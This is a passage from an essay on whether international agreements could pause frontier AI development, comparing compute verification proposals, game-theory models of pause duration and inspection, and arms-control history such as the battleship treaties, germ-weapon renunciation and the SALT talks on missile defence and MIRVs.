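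The draft treaty would prohibit dangerous research, while Plan A would make research public and try to steer companies towards progress that depends on more chips. Openness makes it harder for a company to hide what it is doing, but it also lets a covert project use every published idea. A commenter on Plan A's announcement wanted research kept within a small group of cleared American and Chinese scientists. Another replied that both governments could then secretly use whatever the scientists discovered.

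### Checking what the chips are doing

Counting chips is the easier part of checking an agreement. Inspectors could begin at once by visiting data centres and installing cameras to make sure that no chips leave, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). They would need permission to enter. Fewer visits would be needed if manufacturers built chips that report their own location. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by the cooperation they require. For example, a country can study satellite photographs of another country without its permission, but needs permission to inspect a building there.

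Inspectors also need to know how the chips are being used, because the same chip can train a new model or run an old one. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that others can check, now or soon, how computing power is divided between these uses. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which taps on the network record the data passing through. The operator commits to a fixed version of the records before learning which ones will be checked, and inspectors then examine a random sample on isolated machines.

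If 1% of the recorded work were forbidden training, 300 random checks would find some of it about 95% of the time. Sampling would miss any training in a secret data centre, which would have no taps to record it.

A cheat might also spread a training run across many small, permitted clusters or even ordinary computers, but this is still hard. The largest such run so far reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, by a blogger who contributed to Plan A. He cites the plan's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, far too many to use secretly.

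### Why waiting makes an agreement harder to check

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so. He uses the draft treaty as his model of restraint and looks for developments that would defeat it. The analysis is qualitative and gives no dates or probabilities. Barnett works at the institute that drafted the treaty, so another researcher might judge some of the developments less serious.

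He identifies fifteen, of which he considers five almost impossible to reverse, six difficult and four reversible. Three of the five political ones are reversible, including a government's refusal to admit inspectors, but only one of the ten mainly technical ones is. If he is right, governments that refuse to slow AI now could be unable to slow it later, even if they change their minds.

More efficient algorithms are among the developments that are almost impossible to undo. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous ability now takes a hundred times as much computing power as the draft treaty allows. It would fit under the limit in just over four years at the slow rate, or a little over thirteen months at the fast one. Governments could lower the limit, but they would then have to find and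 monitor smaller clusters. Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need some restrictions on research.

The spread of chips is difficult but not impossible to reverse. Most AI computing power is still in a few large data centres, and a handful of factories make nearly all the best chips. But smuggled chips go unrecorded, and the number of chips in smaller countries is growing quickly. A government that expected a ban might stockpile them. Barnett therefore recommends tracking chips now and using export controls to keep chipmaking concentrated, although such controls also give China a reason to make its own chips.

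Barnett worries most that someone will train a dangerous model before the halt. He counts models that can automate AI research as dangerous, since they could help build more dangerous ones. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and the largest openly available ones fit in about a terabyte of storage. A government could delete its copy and still be unable to prove that no other copies existed. Inspectors would then have to monitor far more computers, because they would need to check the use of models as well as their training.

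By this standard, Plan A's pause comes too late, because it starts only once AI matches top human experts. One possible argument for a later pause is that people benefit from AI for longer and safety researchers get better models to study. These benefits have to outweigh the much harder task of checking compliance afterwards.

### How long a pause could last

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how long two rivals would find a pause worth keeping if either could restart in secret. He combines a model of AI progress with a game between a leader and a follower six months behind.

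The follower advances both through its own research and by learning from the leader. As the gap closes, it has less left to learn, so it needs longer than six months to catch a leader that has stopped. In a simplified version where the pace of research is steady, catching up takes ln(1 + *u*)/*δ* months, where *δ* is the share of the remaining gap that learning closes each month and *u* is the ratio of the follower's progress from learning to its progress from its own research when the leader stops. If *δ* is 13% and *u* is 3.9, catching up takes about 12 months.

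However, chips keep accumulating during the pause. Gan assumes that total computing power doubles every six months, so the later a secret project starts, the faster it advances. The leader then has less time to discover the project and restart its own development, even though the visible gap has not changed.

Both countries can pay for monitoring, and the more they spend, the sooner inspectors are likely to discover a secret project. The intensity of monitoring is the average number of discoveries a month if such a project exists. In Gan's example, a mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country, a race is worth 1.0, and an undetected breakout is worth 3.2 to the country that cheats. A cheating country that is caught in time gets only 1.0, so a 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to deter cheating. But neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the pause, which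 at Gan's assumed cost limits the intensity to 0.0556 discoveries a month.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed to deter cheating | Worth the cost to both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.0445 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.0539 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.0667 | No |

The monitoring becomes too expensive after month 18.9. Gan then changes the assumptions one at a time.

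| Change to the example | Last month in which both would keep the pause |
|---|---|
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both sides must do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worth starting |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never worth starting |

Plan A's pause would last 60 months, far longer than any of these. The time to catch up shrinks because computing power grows, so an agreement that also froze the number of chips would largely stop the shrinkage Gan describes. A commenter on Plan A's announcement suggested similar, tight limits on the supply of chips and thought they might add 15 to 30 years in many cases. More efficient algorithms could still shorten that time.

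There is little reason to trust the exact months, because Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says that no evidence guides some of the values behind them. He also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is valuable in itself. But in his simulation, a follower that cheats throughout a three-year pause overtakes the leader only for a while, and the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first after restarting.

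Deterrence in the model would also do little to reassure a frightened government, because a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time leaves a 68% chance that cheating succeeds. Even with the most monitoring that both countries would pay for at the start, a secret project would succeed about half the time. The governments in Gan's model accept this risk because they expect a rational rival not to try. Real governments may want much better odds, which would require more spending than the model allows.

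Gan also finds that greater fear can weaken an agreement. When he uses his scenario's own estimate that racing carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, the leader would at first rather stay paused than restart and join a race, so a rival can cheat without fearing a response. The agreement works only from month 6.1, when safety research has made racing less deadly, until month 10.4. The same problem arises in the illustrative game when *C* is 2 and *D* is 8, because a state facing a racer does better to stay paused. An agreement might therefore need penalties, such as sanctions, that governments would be willing to impose even when they were afraid to race.

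### Inspecting military data centres

Gan measures the burden of monitoring only by the resources it uses. For an army, the greater drawback may be what inspectors learn. A data centre's location helps an enemy target it, and the number of chips inside indicates how much computing the army can do. The data stored there may include war plans and intelligence reports that reveal their sources. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this tension between transparency and security among the main difficulties of checking an agreement.

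It also lists the difficulty of proving a negative. No number of clean inspections can prove that a country has no hidden cluster, although finding one would prove that it had cheated. Barnett points out that this causes trouble even for an honest government, because if it refuses to open a secret site, its rivals cannot tell whether it is protecting ordinary military work or a forbidden model.

Rivals could learn something about each other's data centers without entering them, from satellite images, electricity supplies and records of chip sales. Governments could also let inspectors count the chips without seeing any data, or switch some chips off and let inspectors confirm that they have no power. Barnett cites the Soviet and American agreements on strategic nuclear weapons as evidence that distrustful rivals sometimes accept intrusive inspection. But inspectors can count missiles without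 learning how a warhead works, while checking a training run requires them to examine the computing itself, or at least a record of it.

A compromise may be easier while armies mostly run models that companies have trained. The United States could open those companies' training sites to inspectors and allow only limited checks at military sites. Inspectors might only have to confirm that a military site was too small for a large training run, or that its chips were not connected in the way such a run requires. These checks would no longer be enough once someone had built a model that was too dangerous to run at all. Inspectors would then need to know which models an army was using and for what, and few governments would agree to disclose that.

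## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Governments have never agreed to pause frontier AI, so anyone judging the proposed agreements has to draw on how other limits fared. The table compares the nine cases on the four questions. It includes the microchip, which nobody tried to limit, as a contrast.

| Case | What the state wanted | What the limit covered | Could rivals check? | Delay |
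|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microchips, 1960s | Light, reliable electronics for missiles and spacecraft | Nothing | No limit to check | None, and government orders sped them up |
| Battleships, 1922–36 | New ships, already approved and in some cases half built | Building capital ships, and their size and guns | Yes, without inspectors | Probably 5 to 10 years |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1946–52 | The bomb, in both Washington and Moscow | Nothing, since every proposal failed | Tests yes, laboratories only with inspectors | None |
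| Nuclear testing, since 1958 | More tests, at least until the 1990s | Explosions, at first with underground tests left free | Yes, except small underground tests | Little for the established powers, more for newcomers |
| Biological weapons, since 1969 | The US Army and Moscow wanted them, the White House did not | Weapons, with research left free | No | 57 years in the United States, none visible in the Soviet Union |
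| AI in Ukraine, since 2022 | Whatever hits the target | A national rule that a person decides on each strike | No | Little |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons, since 2013 | Several powers want to keep the option | Nothing binding | Hardly, because the difference is in software | None that anyone can measure |
| The Pentagon and Claude, 2026 | Claude for all lawful uses | Two uses, in one supplier's contract | Neither side fully | None for frontier AI |
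| Calls to slow AI, 2026 | A lead over rivals, and economic growth | Nothing at home, though Washington restricts China's chips | Partly, through chip sales | None at home, at most a few months in China |

Only the battleship treaties, the halts in nuclear testing and the American renunciation of germ weapons clearly delayed anything. In all three, governments were the only customers, so they could stop the work by no longer paying for it, and no civilian industry stood to lose much. The cases differed in how easily rivals could check compliance. Rivals could see a battleship or an explosion in the atmosphere. The United States gave up germ weapons even though nobody could see whether a laboratory was growing anthrax for a bomb.

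### Whether states want a limit and can keep it

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), by Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth, gives a broad account of why limits on weapons succeed. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington, published it. Scharre and Lamberth reviewed attempts at arms control from ancient bans on poison to modern treaties, and built on criteria that the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof had drawn from similar histories.

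In their account, a limit has to be desirable and feasible. Whether it is desirable depends on a weapon's military value, weighed against how horrible it seems. A weapon can seem horrible because it injures people cruelly, kills civilians indiscriminately or threatens to upset the political or military order. Whether the limit is feasible depends on how clear it is, whether armed forces can comply with it, whether states can verify compliance, and how many states have to agree.

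Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than poison gas, yet states have mostly given up gas and kept nuclear weapons, which are much more useful. Gas still has some military value because it forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, which make it hard to see, breathe and shoot straight. The history of gas suggests that states will sometimes give up a useful weapon if it isn't decisive.

Scharre and Lamberth also find that complete bans hold better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Before the First World War, maritime law required a submarine to surface and warn a merchant ship before sinking it. Germany tried to comply at first, but a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, a later article by Lamberth and Scharre, cites a study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which one side's violations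 almost always led to violations by the other. A rule that a person must approve each drone strike also allows a weapon only in some circumstances, so this record is discouraging for the UN talks.

Several of the nine cases fit this explanation. Germ weapons seemed horrible and, to the White House, not very useful. Fallout frightened the public, and only three governments had to agree on the 1963 test ban. The hydrogen bomb's advocates valued it so highly that the word "genocide" did not deter them. Battleships fit less well, because navies prized them and few people thought them especially cruel. Scharre and Lamberth point out that governments feared a costly arms race, but if expense can make a weapon count as horrible, almost any weapon could qualify.

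Nixon gave up germ weapons, but the Soviet Union judged them worth a huge secret programme, so a weapon's military value depends partly on who is judging it. If we infer that value from what a government eventually did, military value will seem to explain every case. Greenwood's claim about agreements had the same problem. Scharre and Lamberth's reading of history is thoughtful, but they do not test it statistically.

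### Why inspections can reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse to give inspectors unlimited access because the inspectors would also learn things that help an enemy. Such access would remove the fear of secret cheating, which is the usual explanation for why rivals don't agree to stop arming. By agreeing to stop, two rivals that arm at the same pace could keep the same balance of power and save the money.

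They set this out in a game-theory model in which one state may arm and the other watches. In each period, a secret effort to arm succeeds with probability *λ*. If it has not succeeded, the other state detects it with probability *τ*. Arming costs *k*, and success is worth *G* more than being punished. The agreement creates a benefit *S* that the watching state can offer as a reward and later withdraw. If the states value the future as much as the present, an agreement can deter cheating when

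[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The left side is the reward a cheat expects to lose, either because the new weapons appear or because the rival detects the attempt. The right side is what the cheat expects to gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *S* is 20, *G* is 60 and *k* is 1. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of success in each period, the rival needs at least a 17% chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 20%, the rival needs at least a 44% chance.

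A treaty needs no inspectors if spies and satellites can detect enough to deter cheating. Otherwise the arming state has to open its sites, but if it reveals too much, the other side would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the agreement. A treaty with inspectors is possible only if the arming state can reveal enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the other side would exploit it.

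Coe and Vaynman compared the model with documents and histories from three settings: Iraq after 1991, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes, which it planned to resume once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that guarded him. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons. In the early 1930s, British leaders opposed inspections of their forces partly because France would discover how low their stocks were, which the head of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard".

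The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows that negotiators can sometimes reduce this problem. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them at its own factories. The final treaty allowed intrusive inspections but protected the most sensitive sites. At one missile factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones.

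The battleship treaties and the test ban of 1963 fit this account best, since both limited only what rivals could observe from outside. The Baruch Plan fits too, because it required Soviet territory to be open to inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention is harder to explain, because governments signed it even though nobody could check compliance. The model better explains the Soviet cheating that followed. In their appendix, Coe and Vaynman note that even in 1991, after learning of the Soviet programme, the US government opposed inspections, mainly to protect its own work on biological defence.

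The model leaves out states that do not want to arm, so it doesn't apply to Nixon's 1969 decision. It also doesn't apply to the Pentagon's quarrel with a supplier, or to Ukraine, where the war has already begun. It describes American chip controls fairly well, as a costly step that a state takes against a rival's arming when the two have no agreement.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) extends the idea by comparing 24 military technologies on how easily outsiders can tell the military version from the civilian one and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Wide use makes inspections riskier because inspectors see more that has nothing to do with the treaty.

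| | Few other uses | Used throughout the armed forces and the economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Military version looks different** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to a limit | Warships: limits possible with little intrusion |
| **Military version looks the same** | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspections necessary, but tolerable | Drones and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

This helps explain why the UN talks have been so hard, though Russia and the United States publicly objected more to binding rules than to inspections.

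### Technologies left unbuilt

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI law and governance, looks beyond treaties in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). He collected examples of technologies that people delayed, dropped or never built, although many at the time thought them inevitable. He calls the list, a first survey, a work in progress.

Some technologies were held back for reasons that had little to do with danger. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. In the early 1990s the Pentagon's research agency ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. Other cases are closer to deliberate restraint. American, British and Soviet planners abandoned radiological "death dust", and governments gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started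 or considered.

Maas suggests that it seems to have helped states hold back on their own when a technology had a long and uncertain path to any payoff with nothing profitable to sell along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He finds all three conditions weak or missing in AI.

The American renunciation of germ weapons is the clearest match among the nine cases, since the government controlled the programme and protests had drawn attention to it. But these features make it easier for a state to stop without giving it a reason to. The hydrogen bomb also had the first two features in 1949, and Truman went ahead because he feared a Soviet one.

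### Missile defence and multiple warheads

A harder test is to explain why the same governments, in the same talks, limited one weapon but not another. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) from 1969 to 1972. The test is not fully independent, because Scharre and Lamberth already draw on these talks, as do Coe and Vaynman.

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system tracks incoming warheads with radar and fires interceptors to destroy them. The United States and the Soviet Union each feared that the other might build a nationwide defence, strike first and then shoot down the weakened retaliation. A MIRV, or multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, lets one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. The United States began testing MIRVs in 1968. It had stopped adding land-based missiles at 1,054, and MIRVs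 were a cheap way to add warheads to those missiles and overwhelm Soviet interceptors.

In December 1970 Moscow proposed an agreement on missile defence alone, which would have let it keep modernising its missiles, according to *Nixon and Arms Control* (University of Virginia Press). Some American officials also liked the idea, because neither side would need extra missiles to get through the other's defences. Nixon had little money or public support for a larger arms race during the Vietnam War. But Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, shows from US records that he and Kissinger also hoped MIRVs would restore American superiority.

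The ABM Treaty of May 1972 allowed each side two defended sites with 100 interceptors each, and two years later the two sides agreed to keep only one site each. The treaty banned nationwide defence and any interceptors based at sea, in the air or in space, according to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*. A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years. According to the Department of Defense's official history, it did not limit MIRVs or warheads.

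Each side could check the treaty with its own satellites, which could spot interceptor sites and the large radars they needed. Satellites could also count missile silos, but they could not tell how many warheads a missile carried. MIRVs were easier to monitor during development, because they needed flight tests that the other side could track. Time's *SALT A Season for Reason*, written before the talks began, reported that American testing was almost complete. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, wanted to take up a test ban first, but the Pentagon wanted to finish testing.

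Washington later offered a ban on MIRV tests that required inspections inside the Soviet Union and did not cover production. The Americans, who had already tested MIRVs, could have kept making them, while the Soviets could not have finished developing theirs. A member of the American delegation told the broadcaster WGBH that the delegates asked to add a production ban and Washington refused. He also said that senior Soviet officials believed Moscow would have accepted a test ban even though it was behind. Kissinger thought it would not have. The officials' belief is weak evidence of what Soviet leaders would have done, but Washington's refusal to add a production ban shows that it did not try very hard to find out whether they would agree.

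The American advantage was large but brief. In June 1972 Kissinger's deputy calculated that the permitted American missiles would carry about 5,900 warheads, compared with 3,700 for the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in 1974 and, Kieninger reports, added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. At that rate it would have closed the gap in less than five years if the American total had not grown.

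MIRVs also made a first strike more tempting. If it takes two warheads to destroy a missile in its silo, an attacker with one warhead per missile uses up two missiles to destroy one. With three warheads per missile, the same two missiles can destroy three. Smith had warned in 1969 that a partial agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels", much as the battleship treaties had moved money into carriers.

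The accounts predict most of this. Only two states had to agree, which made it easier to limit either weapon. Missile defence was visible and of doubtful value, and Congress soon closed the one American site. MIRVs were valuable, and they were hidden once they had been tested. But Coe and Vaynman's model implies that a test ban was possible before American testing ended, since neither side would have needed inspectors to verify it. The American government passed up that chance because it was ahead and expected to stay ahead.

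*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that governments negotiate for disarmament, stability and advantage, and that Nixon's team pursued all three at once in the ABM Treaty. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state seeking superiority should still prefer to get it as cheaply as possible. That is true, but the state can't negotiate superiority with a rival that would never agree to stay behind. The leading state's belief that its lead will last therefore belongs among the conditions, and in this case the belief was wrong.

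The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. It is hard to say how much the treaty delayed missile defence, because cheap extra warheads would have made a nationwide shield a poor investment anyway.

### What a list of cases leaves out

Weapons that were designed but never built are much less well known than those like the hydrogen bomb. Maas argues that this selection bias, the error of drawing conclusions from an untypical sample, makes restraint look rarer than it is. He adds that once a weapon has been abandoned, people tend to assume that it could never have worked and that governments would otherwise have raced to build it.

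Vaynman and Volpe avoid picking convenient examples by covering every type of weapon on their list, but the list contains only technologies that states have used to arm themselves. A weapon that every government abandoned early would therefore not appear on it.

The opposite error is to count every cancelled project as restraint. Maas's list includes nuclear-powered aircraft, which were costly as well as dangerous, and Edward Teller's plan for a 10,000-megaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. A tiny fraction of that power could destroy any city, so dropping the plan meant giving up little. Some of the abandoned nuclear programmes were more valuable to the states that had them, but South Korea and Taiwan stopped theirs under American pressure, which is evidence that a powerful state can slow others.

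Correcting for both errors requires evidence from before the decision. If a government had paid for a weapon for years, its officers were asking for more and tests had gone well, it probably gave up something it valued by cancelling the weapon. The American germ programme meets that standard, unlike Teller's giant bomb. Maas's survey does not examine its examples in enough detail to show how many would meet the standard. It does show that governments have dropped promising projects for many reasons, so the claim that they never do is too strong.

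The nine cases in the table are not a random sample. Four concern AI since 2013 and are still developing, so a delay of zero may mean only that it is too early to tell. Most of the older cases are famous because the stakes were high, so the sample probably gives a more pessimistic picture than the full record would.

### Frontier AI on each condition

| Condition | Frontier AI in late 2026 | Closest earlier case |
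|---|---|---|
| Military value | Useful for intelligence, planning and cyber operations, and decisive only if forecasts of superintelligence are right | The hydrogen bomb, as its advocates saw it |
| Civilian value | Very high, and the main source of money | Microchips from the late 1960s |
| Number of leading states | Two, each with several companies | The missile talks of 1969–72 |
| Visibility | Large data centres are easy to find, but the work inside is not easy to identify | Battleships for the buildings, germ laboratories for the work |
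| Substitutes | Better algorithms, smaller models, and wider use of existing models | Carriers, underground tests and MIRVs |
| Risk to the owner | Possible loss of control over the system | None close |

The small number of leading states is the most favourable condition for slowing AI. Scharre and Lamberth doubted that anyone could contain AI in general, because so many people can build it, but saw more promise in controlling chips while only a few companies could make them. In 2022 they were unsure whether very large training runs would be worth the money. Companies have since bet hundreds of billions of dollars that they will be, which for now keeps the most capable models in a few places that governments can find.

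Civilian value is the factor least favourable to limiting AI. None of the limits that clearly worked took away anything that ordinary businesses were buying in large amounts. Aviation is the closest precedent, and the battleship treaties did not restrict aircraft. By Vaynman and Volpe's standards, AI as a whole belongs in the category least suited to arms control, alongside drones and cyber weapons.

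A narrower limit on very large training runs would be easier to verify. Arms control has often limited something visible in place of the thing governments fear. Several Cold War treaties banned whole classes of missiles, whatever their warheads, because nobody could easily check which ones were nuclear. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states worried about swarms of autonomous drones could ban all small armed drones. Such rules also forbid harmless things, and the harmless uses of AI would be worth a great deal.

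Coe and Vaynman's model suggests that inspections would be easiest to accept in privately owned data centres in a country with a free press, where outsiders already know a lot. They would be harder to accept in China, where the government controls the press, and at military sites anywhere. The chance of detection must also be higher when a successful breakout would be worth more. If leaders expected superintelligence to decide the balance of power, they would demand far more certainty of detection than the battleship powers did, even with the technical checks researchers have proposed.

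The three cases about military use of today's AI are least like a pause, because none of them involved the training of larger models. The 2026 calls are closest to a pause in subject, but no government has acted on them in a way that would test the other conditions.

Frontier AI poses a greater risk to its owner than the technology in any earlier case. Fallout reached the countries that tested bombs, and anthrax from a Soviet laboratory killed Soviet citizens, but the governments could survive these harms and continued their programs for years. A state that lost control of a superintelligence might not be able to correct its mistake. That gives even the leading state a reason to stop, which Nixon did not have with MIRVs. But leaders will act on that reason only if they take the danger seriously before it arrives, and the MIRV decision is not encouraging. The White House went ahead even though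 the government's own arms control agency forecast in 1969 that the largest Soviet missiles could carry eight warheads each by 1978.

Some of these conditions can change without any change in the technology. Soviet leaders accepted inspections in the 1980s after concluding that their generals' secrecy hid incompetence more than it protected military strength. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or during social unrest can make arms control possible between enemies. A proposal that fails under one pair of governments may succeed under the next, provided that nobody has yet reached a stage comparable to the completion of the MIRV tests.
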